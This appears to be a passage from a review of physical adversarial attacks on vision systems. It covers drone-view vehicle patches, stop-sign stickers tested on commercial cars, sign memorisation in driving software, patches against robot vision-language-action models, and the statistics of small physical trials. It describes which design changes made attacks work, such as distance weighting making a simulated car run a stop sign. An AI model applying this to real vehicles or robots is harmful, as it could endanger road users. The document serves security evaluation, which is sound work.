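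|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof, optimised | 72.59% | 5.98% | 74.9% | 71.5% |
| Around the car, optimised | 85.51% | 7.46% | 57.1% | 25.2% |
| Roof, random pattern | 29.06% | 20.01% | No test | No test |
| Around the car, random pattern | 20.65% | 27.28% | No test | No test |

Woo and Lee credit their table to Du and colleagues, whose 2021 experiment produced the physical figures. All 11 physical scores and the total video frame counts match between the two papers. Du and colleagues had already reported the reversal, with digital reductions of 81.4% for the strips and 71.2% for the roof patch. A reviewer who treated the two papers as separate physical tests would count one experiment twice.

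That experiment is a narrow basis for a general rule because it compared the two designs on only two parked cars, in sunlight, filmed from the tenth floor of a building. The 4,699 frames with patches from that street amount to only about three minutes of video at 25 frames per second. The roof patch worked better in shade than in sun on the white car, but about equally well in both on the grey one.

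Woo and Lee suggest that the roof patch did better because it moves with the car and stays visible, whereas the strips depend on their exact position. Movement can't explain a difference between parked cars, but small placement errors could. So could the shape of the strips, which were only 20 centimetres wide and may have lost their detail sooner. No one has tested these explanations separately.

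The reversal also depends on the measure. By mAP, the roof patch was already slightly stronger in the digital test (5.98% against 7.46%), so researchers who used only mAP would have found no change in the ranking.

Part of the roof patch's success may come simply from covering the car. In the digital test, a random pattern on the roof cut mAP from 56.22% to 20.01%, about 72% of the drop that the optimised patch caused. The physical trials had no random patch for comparison. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) likewise attributes much of the success reported in its setting to an effect that any object of similar size would have.

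### Patches that failed from the air

Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, found that physical patches had no effect when viewed from the air. They attacked four versions of the detector Faster R-CNN, three of them retrained on images from satellites, aircraft or a drone. The patches were effective on image files. The version retrained on drone images had an mAP of 0.71 both on clean images and with a random patch, but only 0.02 with an optimised patch of the same size. Its average recall, which reflects how many real vehicles the detector finds, fell only from 0.77 to 0.73. The optimised patch therefore produced many false detections but hid few vehicles.

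They then printed patches in several formats, including on paper about 1.2 metres square. They fixed these to a jeep or laid them along its route, and filmed it from a drone in the California desert. In 22 videos, most shot from about 120 metres up, they found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

Further checks narrowed down the cause. Close-up phone photographs of the printed patches caused many false detections, while a photograph of a white wall caused none, so printing had not destroyed the effect. A patch inserted digitally into an image of the desert site also worked, so the scenery was probably not the cause. Hartnett and colleagues suspect the change of scale. In one digital example, shrinking either the patch or the background to 89.5% of its original size removed the effect.

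Only one patch, 160 pixels wide, was optimised using expectation over transformation, which randomly resized it to between half and double its size. It did no better than the others, probably because the range of sizes was too small. From 120 metres up, a typical drone camera with a 70-degree horizontal field of view would show a 1.2-metre patch as only about 14 pixels wide in a 1,920-pixel-wide frame.

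Du and colleagues' roof patches were about as wide as the ones Hartnett and colleagues tested in the desert, and they did lower the detector's scores. But Du and colleagues filmed from 40 and 60 metres, matched the size of the digital patch to the planned print, and optimised it on hundreds of photographs of the same street or car park. The desert failure is good evidence that a strong digital result can disappear completely outdoors, but weaker evidence about a well-prepared attacker. Hartnett and colleagues partly acknowledge this. They used one attack method and modest computing resources, and caution that they did not explore the possible settings systematically.

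### Average success rates across the literature

These experiments are consistent with Shapira and colleagues' finding that attacks in the FRAME dataset had higher success rates in digital tests than in physical ones. The FRAME comparison covers far more attacks, but its digital and physical averages don't come from the same set of patterns, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much less often an attack succeeds once it is printed and photographed.

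The bias could make the loss look smaller or larger than it is. If researchers print only their strongest candidates, the physical average is too high and the true loss is larger than it appears in the dataset. If physical studies more often attack detectors, which are harder to fool than classifiers, part of the difference comes from the target rather than the camera. Measuring the loss requires using the same pattern, model and definition of success in both settings.

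### High success rates at short range

Several papers report that their attacks kept working after printing. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes patches meant to hide people from detectors. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) targets detectors of vehicles and people. *CAAP* (2026) describes an attack on palmprint recognition, and *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) includes a small trial with a patch on a bottle. The table compares these papers with the two aerial studies.

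| Work | Model in the physical test | Distance | Physical trials | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hartnett and colleagues | Four versions of Faster R-CNN | Mostly about 120 m | 22 videos | No working frame |
| Du and colleagues | YOLOv3 | 40 m and 60 m | 5,783 frames with patches, three cars | Objectness down by 25% to 80% |
| Yan and colleagues | Not named | 0.5 m to 1.5 m | 180 | High success, rates only in a chart |
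| Zhu and colleagues | Not named | Not given | Example pictures | High success, no rates |
| *CAAP* | Several palmprint models | Matched to the original dataset | 400 images of 10 people | High untargeted success |
| *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* | YOLOv5 | 40 cm to 54 cm | Four conditions | Two wrong labels, two wrong boxes |

The short distances explain much of the apparent disagreement. Yan and colleagues used a patch 24 centimetres wide and described 1.5 metres as far range. At that distance, the patch looks as wide as the 1.2-metre desert patch would from about 7.5 metres. Their success is therefore compatible with the failure from 120 metres, but it is little evidence that a patch would work against a surveillance camera at the far end of a car park.

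An adversarial patch can do less harm when the camera is a few metres farther away. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) describes a test of 30 patches with a phone camera at three, six and nine metres. The detector's average precision rose from 60% to 85% as the distance increased. The test also varied light and angle, but it produced only 540 frames, an average of 18 per patch. Defences that did well on image files were generally robust in the physical test too, with the exception of one called PAD. It fell behind many others in front of a real camera because it often mistook people for patches.

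The number of trials limits how precise the success rates can be. Yan and colleagues ran 20 trials for each of nine combinations of distance and angle. Even if all 20 trials of one combination succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would extend down to about 83%. Zhu and colleagues give no physical success rates. Their digital test included plain grey, white and random patches, which left the detectors much more accurate than the optimised patch did. Their physical pictures, however, compare the optimised patch only with no patch.

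Reported success rates depend just as much on how success is defined. In *CAAP*'s targeted test, the attack counted as a success if at least one of a person's 20 images matched the chosen identity. If each image had an independent 5% chance of matching, the attack would succeed for 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% of people. The rule makes sense for a scanner that allows 20 attempts, but the result isn't comparable with a rate per image. In the bottle trial, YOLOv5 still labelled the object "bottle" in two of the four conditions, once with a confidence of 0.81, but drew the box in the wrong place. The attack's success rate is 100% if a misplaced box counts as a success and 50% if it doesn't.

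*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) reports that its camouflage pattern had success rates of 65.71%, 72.76% and 70.63% in physical tests against three groups of models. The rates were higher in simulation, and the paper attributes the gap mainly to differences between the simulated and real scenes. The tests used a real material and a real camera, but the target was a 1:18 scale model car, not a full-size car on the road.

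*AdvScene* (2026) criticises the literature for reporting results at only a few distances or viewpoints, which leaves the results in between unknown. Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026) came closer to covering a whole scene in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*. They photographed a licence plate with and without a printed surround from a grid of positions, in four kinds of light, and analysed how strongly distance and angle affected the result. Reviewers can use such data to see where an attack stops working.

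## From a fooled model to a failed system

An adversarial pattern shown to a camera can change a model's output, but in a car, other software processes that output before the brakes or steering respond. This software may correct the error, or turn a brief error into a lasting one. An attack's success rate per video frame can therefore overstate or understate the danger.

### How a driving system handles a wrong output

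An object detector processes each camera frame separately, and a tracker links its detections over time. In a common design, the tracker starts following an object once the detector has found it in H consecutive frames, and drops it only after R consecutive frames without a detection. Wang and colleagues (2023) give H = 4 and R = 6 for Baidu Apollo, an industrial driving system. If an attack hides a stop sign from the detector in a random half of all frames, the chance that the sign is hidden in six given consecutive frames is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. If the attack works in 90% of frames, the chance is 53%.

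The distance at which the error occurs matters too. A car travelling at speed v and braking with deceleration a stops in a distance of v²/2a. At 35 miles per hour, this is about 20 metres with hard braking (6 m/s²) and 36 metres with gentle braking (3.4 m/s²). If the detector misses a sign at 45 metres but finds it at 30, a car that can brake hard still stops in time. An attack that hides the sign only in the last five metres also fails, because the car is already braking by then.

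If a pattern hides a vehicle from the camera, lidar or radar may still detect it. Zhang and colleagues examined 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, and only four had been tested on a system that combines sensors, so there is little evidence of how often such attacks would work on one. Combined sensors can also be fooled. One group 3D-printed a traffic cone that neither the camera nor the lidar software detected. Traffic sign recognition often relies on the camera alone. In 2024, Wang and colleagues looked at 13 car brands that offer it, and for 12 of them found no evidence that it uses anything else.

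In *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri stress the opposite risk. They write that a weakness in perception rarely stays isolated, and that later stages can amplify its effects. They assume this in their review of 237 papers and did not measure it, but Zhang and colleagues describe a way it could happen. An attacker who fires laser pulses at a lidar sensor would find it hard to create a fake vehicle less than five metres ahead, close enough to trigger hard braking. A fake moving vehicle farther away is easier to create. The tracker would follow it, the prediction software could extend its path into the car's own lane, and the planner would then brake to avoid hitting a vehicle that doesn't exist.

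### Stop signs and a simulated car

Wang and colleagues tested five pairings of attack and detector in their 2023 study. In one, the RP2 sticker hid a stop sign from YOLO v2 in 71.2% of cases. The average success rate against the detectors was about 45%. But no attack made the simulated car cross the stop line at any speed at which the car stopped for a clean sign.

One of these pairings shows how this can happen. FTE, an attack from 2022, had an average success rate of 41.0% across all distances against the detector YOLO v5. It hid the sign in at least 96% of frames beyond 30 metres, but in less than 1% of frames between five and 20 metres. Between 20 and 25 metres, just before a car travelling at 35 miles per hour must start braking hard, the detector found the sign in 88% of frames.

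The result depended on how hard the car could brake. When Wang and colleagues limited the simulated car to gentle braking, the same attack made it run the stop sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another driving system. With hard braking, the car never ran the sign. The finding of "no system-level effect" therefore reflected the particular cars and speeds tested as well as the attacks.

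Two changes to the sticker design later made the simulated car run the sign. The first was to weight each apparent size by how long the car sees it. A sign's apparent size s is inversely proportional to its distance, so a car approaching at constant speed sees small sizes for much longer than large ones, and the correct weight is proportional to 1/s². Earlier designers had given every size in their range equal weight. The second change was to optimise the stickers only for distances between the point where the car must brake and the farthest point at which the detector finds a clean sign.

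The new weights alone raised RP2's success rate over all distances only from 71.2% to 74.2%, but they raised the share of runs in which the car ran the stop sign from 0% to 90%. At the distances that mattered for stopping, the success rate rose from 33.1% to 54.7%. Reviewers who compared only the overall rates would conclude that the two attacks were almost equally strong.

The attacks did have an effect in tests with pedestrians. With a published T-shirt pattern, 47% of simulated runs on average ended in a collision, and with a redesigned version, 82% did. Wang and colleagues inserted the patterns digitally into road videos. Their results table gives no collision rate for an ordinary shirt, so it's unclear how many of the collisions the patterns caused.

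### Six successes in 90 drives

The 2024 study, which the group presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tested hiding attacks on products. Wang and colleagues used three attacks that had transferred between models in earlier physical tests: RP2, FTE and SIB (from *Seeing isn't Believing*). They computed each attack against two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. Of the four cars, one recognised only stop signs, two only speed limits, and one both. This made five pairs of car and sign and, with six stickers for each pair, 30 combinations.

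They drove past each sign three times, starting about 50 metres away. They checked the display before the car passed a stop sign, but as it passed a speed limit sign, because the cars didn't show a new limit until that point. All the cars displayed the clean signs every time.

| Attack | Average transfer success in the original paper | Car 2, stop sign, YOLO v5 surrogate | Car 2, stop sign, Faster R-CNN surrogate | Other four pairs of car and sign, both surrogates |
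|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 24 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 24 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 24 |

Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations had no effect, and the overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Yet RP2, which had transferred least between academic models, worked every time in one combination, and FTE, which had transferred best, never worked. The original transfer rates were too high on average, too low for one product, and a poor guide to which attack would work. Errors in rebuilding the attacks probably don't explain FTE's failure. Wang and colleagues worked without the original code, but their version of FTE succeeded 98.7% of the time against the model it was designed for, close to the published 98.8%.

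The 6.67% is also much less precise than an estimate from 90 independent drives would be. Wang and colleagues report that it is statistically significant across the 30 combinations (p < 0.02), but these are not independent trials, because each car's results depend on a single recognition system. Both successful combinations involved the same car and the same sign. At least one attack fooled one of the four car models. Even if those four had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of models that at least one of these attacks can fool would run from below 1% to about 81%. Three successes in three drives are likewise compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%.

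Wang and colleagues estimate that their findings apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They added up the total sales of five brands, but had tested only one model from each of four of them. The figure would hold only if all models of a brand used the same system, so "at least" is not justified.

An average over attacks also differs from the risk to a particular car. An attacker who knew which of the six stickers worked on Car 2 would use only that one.

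### Signs that stay in memory

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars stored signs after detecting them. To test this, they parked each car, displayed a sign in front of it for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had stood. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present after a minute, whereas an ordinary tracker typically keeps an object for at most three seconds. These cars kept the sign until they had passed its position. The team calls this spatial memorisation.

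Memorisation affects hiding attacks and appearing attacks, which make the system detect a sign that isn't there, in opposite ways. Suppose a car has n separate chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and the attack succeeds at each with probability p. To hide a real sign, the attack must succeed every time, because a single detection puts the sign in memory. To make a false sign appear, it needs to succeed only once:

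P(sign stays hidden) = pⁿ

P(false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.9 and n = 10, the hiding attack succeeds in 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of drives. The appearing attack fails only if all ten attempts fail, a probability of 0.1¹⁰, so it succeeds in nearly 100% of drives. With p = 0.5, the hiding attack succeeds in about 0.1% of drives and the appearing attack in about 99.9%. Two attacks with the same success rate per attempt can therefore pose very different threats.

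A slower car has more chances to detect the sign. If it can detect the sign from 30 metres away and needs one second to store it, it has about 13 chances at five miles per hour but only about two at 35. With p = 0.9, hiding would succeed in 24% of slow drives and 82% of fast ones. Wang and colleagues drove at five miles per hour for safety, so their tests may underestimate how well hiding attacks would work at normal speeds on cars that store signs.

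Memorisation cannot explain all the failed attacks on the commercial cars. Car 1, which does not memorise signs, resisted all six stop-sign stickers, while the only car the stickers fooled does memorise them. Poor transfer to the manufacturers' models is an equally plausible explanation, and nobody outside the companies can separate the two effects without access to those models. Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the cars, so the claim that memorisation makes appearing attacks easier on commercial cars is a prediction from the formula.

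### When frames are not independent

Both formulas assume that success at one moment is independent of success at the next. But successive frames show the same sign in nearly the same light from nearly the same position, so an attack that works in one frame will probably work in the next. In the extreme case, an attack works throughout a drive or not at all, and both probabilities equal p. With p = 0.9, hiding and appearing attacks would each succeed in 90% of drives.

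Real drives probably lie somewhere in between. Suppose an attack always works under cloud but works at 80% of moments in sunshine, and half of all drives take place in each. The average success rate is still 90%, but over ten moments, hiding succeeds in (1 + 0.8¹⁰)/2, or 55%, of drives instead of 35%. For the same average, this kind of dependence makes hiding more likely to succeed than the formula predicts, and appearing less likely.

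If success varies with distance in the same way on every drive, hiding a sign becomes harder instead. Wang and colleagues give the example of an attack that never works in one half of the approach and always works in the other. Its average success rate is 50%, yet it never hides a real sign and always makes a false one appear. If the attack had an independent 50% chance of working at each of two moments, it would hide a real sign 25% of the time and make a false one appear 75% of the time.

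In their 2023 simulation, Wang and colleagues removed detections at random, at the rate they had measured for each distance. Real misses probably come in longer runs, and a tracker drops a sign only after several misses in a row. The simulation may therefore have underestimated how often the original attacks would make a car run a stop sign.

### The two system-level metrics

Wang and colleagues turned the idea of memorisation into two metrics, so that researchers without a car could estimate its effect. They divide the approach into k distance bands and measure the success rate in each, fᵢ for hiding or gᵢ for appearing:

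SysHA = ∏ᵢ fᵢ^(d / (k·v·t))

SysAA = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − gᵢ)^(d / (k·v·t))

Here d is the distance from which the model detects a clean sign, v is the car's speed and t is the shortest time the system needs to store a sign. The car covers v·t metres in that time, so it has d/(v·t) chances to detect the sign. The exponent divides these chances equally among the bands. If all the bands have the same success rate, the metrics reduce to the two simple formulas with n = d/(v·t). The metrics let the success rate vary with distance, but still treat successes at different moments as independent.

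For printed stickers tested against the models they were designed for, the average success rate per frame and SysHA were:

- RP2: 56.8% and 6.6%
- SIB: 87.1% and 45.1%
- FTE: 47.5% and 5.2%

The six distance-specific success rates behind RP2's 56.8% are identical to those in the 2023 study, so Wang and colleagues probably reused the same recordings. If so, one set of videos produced success rates of 71.2% up to 45 metres, 56.8% up to 30 metres, and 6.6% after allowing for memorisation, which a reviewer could easily mistake for the results of three experiments.

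The 6.6% depends heavily on the storage time t, which nobody outside the manufacturers knows precisely. The parked-car test showed only that one second was enough. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged SysHA over values of t from 0.05 to one second and speeds from 25 to 35 miles per hour. At 35 miles per hour, the same RP2 measurements give a SysHA of about 20% if t is one second but only 0.2% if it is a quarter of a second, so the size of the correction is less reliable than its direction.

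The metrics can also reverse a ranking. SIB has a hiding version and an appearing version. Against the original model, the hiding version's success rate per frame was about three times the appearing version's, but its SysHA was 45.1%, while the appearing version's SysAA was 87.6%.

SysHA averaged 12.6% over the three hiding attacks against other academic models. Wang and colleagues note that this is close to the low success rate on the commercial cars, and take this as a sign that memorisation is a major cause. But the 12.6% is based on normal road speeds. The formula would give a lower figure at the five miles per hour used in the actual drives, so the similarity is weak evidence.

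### Attacks that made vehicles fail

Many attacks have made whole vehicles fail, mostly in simulation. The taxonomy by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues covers 18 papers on cars and three on drones, selected from 9,748 search results. It includes only attacks that made a vehicle fail, so it shows how attacks can succeed but not how often they do.

The reviewers sorted the papers into 12 categories, including the attacker's knowledge, the attacked model and the resulting failure, and then traced how errors led to failures. Missed or imaginary objects typically led to sudden braking or a crash. Wrong steering angles made cars leave their lane or the road. In one experiment, printed patches that looked like dirt on the road steered a lane-centring system off course. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) notes that this happened before a driver could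 react. A model that outputs steering commands has no later tracking stage to filter out its errors.

Some attacks cause a crash mainly by slowing the software down. SlowTrack, one of the attacks in the taxonomy, fills the detector's output with fake objects, so tracking takes longer and the car reacts too late. It caused crashes in 95% of cases. A test that checked only whether the detector still found the real objects could miss the attack.

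Researchers increasingly test driving systems in a closed loop, where the vehicle's actions change what its sensors record next. Open-loop tests compare a model's outputs with a recorded drive, so an early steering error cannot put the car in a worse position later. *AD²* (2026) tests end-to-end systems, which use one model to turn sensor data into driving commands, in a closed loop with and without attacks. *MetAdv* (2025) describes a shared platform that includes 23 digital and 10 physical attacks and lets researchers connect a simulator to driving hardware or a whole vehicle.

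### Robots that turn images into movements

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bottle into the pot", and outputs a robot's movements. The robot keeps taking new images as it moves, so it can sometimes correct a mistake even without a separate object tracker. Researchers usually score whether the robot completes the task, so even their simulated tests evaluate the whole system.

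Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, placed a patterned sphere with a radius of three centimetres in a robot's workspace. They optimised the pattern in simulation against two models, RDT and Pi0, then printed the sphere and tested it on a real two-armed robot. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) tested a printed patch, 18 centimetres wide, against the model OpenVLA on a real arm, with 50 trials per task with the patch and 50 without. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tested patches against OpenVLA in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark.

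| Work | Test | Tasks completed without attack | With attack | With a harmless patch or object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | RDT, real robot, five tasks | 43.2% | 17.6% | Not reported |
| Yang and colleagues | Pi0, real robot, five tasks | 60.2% | 28.4% | Not reported |
| *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks* | OpenVLA, real arm, bottle into pot | 72% | 12% | Not reported |
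| *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks* | OpenVLA, real arm, toy tiger between bowls | 58% | 8% | Not reported |
| *Hidden in Plain Sight* | OpenVLA, simulation, black-box attack | 76.5% | 14.0% | 60.5% |

These are large effects on whole tasks, but the robots also failed often without an attack. *Hidden in Plain Sight* reports an attack success rate of 86.0%, which counts every failed task. Without a patch, 23.5% of tasks failed, and a harmless patch raised this to 39.5%. Only the remaining 46.5 percentage points are clearly due to the optimised pattern. The tests on real robots had no harmless patch for comparison, so part of their effect could come from the presence of any unfamiliar object.

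Reports can also mix up two kinds of percentage. Yang and colleagues write that success rates on the real robot dropped by 81.4% and 82.2% compared with simulation, but their results table shows that these are the shares of the simulated effect that remained. The actual drops were 25.6 and 31.8 percentage points.

An attack's reported success rate also depends on whether delaying the robot counts as a success. In one set of simulated tasks, the attack in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* made the robot fail 33.4% of the time when the attacker had seen only the first ten frames. Counting delays as partial successes raised the figure to 67.6%. These tasks involve short, tightly constrained movements, and the robot often corrected small deviations before the end.

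*When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) suggests that software that smooths movements and the mechanics of the arm also help real robots by partly compensating for wrong decisions. But its own patches caused failures in all three real trials it describes. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a real arm stopped when the patch came into view, resumed when the researchers removed it, and stopped again when they put it back. This demonstration is good evidence that the patch was the cause, but it does not provide a success rate. The newest of these studies, *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026), extends closed-loop testing to five robot models and four sets of tasks, and reports that its patches transfer between models.

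### Which way a model-level score errs

The size of the error varies from system to system, but its likely direction depends on what the attacker wants to achieve.

| Attacker's goal | What the system must do wrong | Likely error of a model-level success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hide a sign or object | Miss it for long enough, at the distances that matter | Too high |
| Make a false sign appear, with memorisation | Detect it once | Too low |
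| Make a false object appear, with a tracker but no memorisation | Detect it in several frames in a row | Too high if detections are scattered |
| Turn one sign into another | Keep the wrong sign in memory | Either |
| Slow the software down | React too late | Can miss the attack entirely |
| Make a robot fail its task | Not recover before the task ends | Too high if the robot corrects itself, too low if errors build up |

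When an attack makes a car detect one sign as another, the outcome depends on whether a new detection replaces the stored sign. If it doesn't, the car uses its first detection, which it usually makes from far away. If it does, the car uses the last speed limit it detects before passing the sign. Wang and colleagues did not test which rule the commercial cars follow.

Scores for defences err in the opposite direction. Suppose a defence lowers an attack's success rate at each of ten independent moments from 90% to 50%. On a car that memorises signs, hiding attacks would then succeed in 0.1% of drives instead of 35%, but appearing attacks would still succeed in 99.9%, down from almost 100%.

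## What physical trials and simulations can show

Researchers can call an attack physically tested after photographing one person in one shirt. Such a test is stronger evidence if it includes more independent trials and if a harmless object would not have had the same effect. Simulations can produce thousands of images under controlled conditions, but their success rates are evidence about real attacks only if someone has compared simulated results with physical ones.

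### Small samples in tests of wearable attacks

Albert, Delano and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Testing in the Real World*, audited seven papers on caps, clothing and eyewear meant to fool person detectors or face recognition. Two papers had a single wearer, four had three, five, five and ten, and one did not make the number clear. Only one paper reported the wearers' race. Many wearers were the researchers themselves or their friends and colleagues.

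None of the seven papers discussed consent procedures or ethics board approval. Albert and colleagues suggest that researchers who tested on themselves or friends may not have considered themselves or their friends study participants. Only one paper discussed possible harm. Its researchers tested a cap that shone infrared light at the wearer's face, and they gave the medical risk as their reason for recruiting few volunteers.

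A pattern on a shirt may stretch differently on a taller or heavier person, and skin colour or texture might affect other attacks. A test with one wearer can't show whether such differences matter. If a shirt works only on people built like its designers, its published success rate overstates both the threat to the detector and the protection for the wearer. Overstating the protection can be dangerous. Advocates had approached several members of the audit team about using such attacks in high-risk situations.

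The audit does not show how common these problems were across the field, because Albert and colleagues paid particular attention to papers with wide press coverage and left out attacks on objects such as stop signs. It is also unclear whether practice has improved since. The 2025 clothing study had two wearers and the 2026 palmprint study had ten participants, both within the range the audit found, but two papers can't establish a trend, so someone would have to repeat the audit on recent papers.

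### What a run of failures can rule out

Suppose an attack fails in all of 20 independent trials. If its true success rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)²⁰. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%. For n trials without a success, it is:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an attack fails in all 20 trials, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 14%. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a success rate of 30%, but not against one of 10%, because an attack with a 10% success rate would still fail 20 times in a row in about 12% of such experiments. The same reasoning gives a lower bound of 0.05^(1/n) when all n trials succeed.

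| Independent trials | No successes: true rate could be as high as | Only successes: true rate could be as low as |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 37% |
| 10 | 26% | 74% |
| 20 | 14% | 86% |
| 100 | 3% | 97% |
| 300 | 1% | 99% |

These are one-sided 95% bounds. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, which raises the upper limit for 20 failures to about 17%.

Hartnett and colleagues filmed 22 desert videos in which the attack did not work in any frame. If each video were an independent trial of the same attack, the upper bound on its success rate would be about 13%. They filmed several different patches, so the bound for any one of them is looser.

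### Why frames are not independent trials

The formula assumes independent trials, but frames from one video are not independent because they show the same object under nearly the same conditions.

*Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) reports that a detector in a moving car missed a 3D-printed object in all 36 frames. If the frames were independent trials, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on the attack's success rate would be 92%. If they all came from one drive, they would count as a single successful trial for estimating how often the attack works per drive, and the lower bound would be 5%.

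Most cases lie between these extremes. If N frames come from groups of m frames each, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two frames in the same group, the frames are worth roughly this many independent trials:

n_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Ten videos of 100 frames each contain 1,000 frames. If the correlation between frames in the same video is 0.5, they provide about as much information as 20 independent trials. If the correlation is unknown, counting each video as one trial gives a cautious estimate.

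The right unit of analysis depends on the conclusion. Twenty separate drives past one sign in one car can show how reliably the attack works on that car, but provide little information about other cars. Simulations have the same problem. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, evaluated attacks on 2,534 rendered views of only three vehicles. They therefore calculated confidence intervals by resampling vehicles, and they note that narrower intervals would require more vehicle models.

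### A patch made for one printer

Shrestha and colleagues designed decals for the flat top of a vehicle as seen from a drone looking almost straight down. They tested the decals on four object detectors and seven segmentation models, which label each pixel of an image, for example as vehicle or road.

Designers usually penalise unprintable colours using a generic list. Shrestha and colleagues instead measured the range of colours their own printer could reproduce. They printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and compared each colour with the one requested. The median difference was 14.4 on the CIEDE2000 scale, where a difference of one is barely visible. The printed colours were also about 46% less saturated.

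They then optimised two patches with the same 17 settings, restricting one to colours the printer had reproduced and the other to an evenly spaced set of screen colours. In the first run, the printable patch was stronger against all six segmentation models with a fixed list of classes, although it would be expected to be weaker. After two more runs from different random starting points, it was clearly stronger against only three of the six, and on average it was weaker against one. The screen-colour patch was reliably stronger against two detectors and against CLIPSeg, a segmentation model that takes a text description of what to find.

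Tests of eleven more patches showed that neither the number of colours nor their saturation explained the result. Three random palettes with the same number of colours and similar lightness and saturation had success rates of 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6%. All these tests were simulated, so they don't show how the patches would perform after printing. But they are good evidence that restricting a patch to printable colours does not always weaken it, and that a pattern seen in a single optimisation run may not hold in later runs.

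### Size-matched controls

A decal can make a detector miss a vehicle just by covering part of it. To separate this effect from the pattern's effect, Shrestha and colleagues placed an unoptimised design of the same size on the same vehicles. They call this control "optimized" in the abstract but define it as unoptimised in the methods section, so a reviewer who relied on the abstract would record the wrong comparison.

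They subtract the control's success rate from the optimised decal's. The table gives both rates for the decal made with the measured printer colours, and the control's rate as a share of the decal's.

| Model | Task | Optimised decal | Control | Control as share of decal's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | Detection | 5.3% | 4.9% | 92% |
| YOLOv8n | Detection | 4.1% | 3.7% | 90% |
| RetinaNet | Detection | 5.1% | 3.4% | 67% |
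| Faster R-CNN | Detection | 2.9% | 1.1% | 38% |
| CLIPSeg, prompt "a car" | Segmentation | 43.3% | 32.6% | 75% |
| DeepLabv3-R101 | Segmentation | 76.8% | 17.3% | 23% |
| SegFormer-B0 | Segmentation | 12.7% | 0.1% | 1% |

For three of the four detectors, most of the apparent success would have occurred with any similar decal. Shrestha and colleagues write that the control accounts for between half and nine tenths of the raw detection rates, but their figures for Faster R-CNN are lower. The segmentation results vary much more, so reviewers have no standard correction to apply to studies without a control.

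The control's appearance matters as well as its size. A plain grey square of the same size fooled SegFormer-B0 in 8.2% of cases, compared with 0.1% for the unoptimised design. The optimised decal therefore adds 12.6 percentage points over the unoptimised design but only 4.5 over the grey square. Testing several harmless objects as controls would show how much the conclusion depends on which one is used.

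Some attacks have effects that controls do not reproduce. *LiDAttack* (2024) describes an indoor test in which printed adversarial objects misled a lidar detector, but ordinary objects placed beside a target did not. Such a comparison isolates the effect of the shape if the ordinary objects are about the same size. Controls matter less for targeted attacks, because a harmless object is unlikely to make a model output the exact label the attacker chose.

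### A physical test with no successes in range

Shrestha and colleagues also printed the decal with the measured colours and put it on two die-cast model vehicles. A vehicle's length in pixels is proportional to its real length divided by its distance from the camera, so a small model photographed from nearby can appear as large as a full-size vehicle seen from a drone. They took 24 pairs of photographs, each pair showing a model with and without the decal from the same position. In 21 pairs, the model appeared as large as a full-size vehicle would from an altitude within the range they had simulated.

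The detector found the vehicle in all 21 photographs without the decal and in all 21 with it. The upper bound on the decal's success rate after 21 failures in 21 trials is 13.3%, which is above the 12.1% success rate in simulation. If the true rate were 12.1%, 21 independent trials would all fail about 7% of the time. Shrestha and colleagues therefore conclude only that they did not detect a transfer from simulation to the physical test. They estimate that measuring a rate this low would take around 100 pairs of photographs.

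Even the 13.3% bound is too low, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera poses. Counting each pose as one trial raises the bound to about 35%. Shrestha and colleagues did treat the poses as independent units when they analysed the detector's confidence, which fell by 0.024 on average but by only 0.003 when one unusual pose was excluded.

The three excluded pairs were the close-ups of one vehicle. The detector found the clean vehicle in two of them, and the decal succeeded in one of those two. Shrestha and colleagues disclose this and exclude the pairs because the equivalent altitudes were too low, which is reasonable for a bound on the simulated range. Including the two pairs in which the detector found the clean vehicle would make the result one success in 23, with an upper bound of about 19%.

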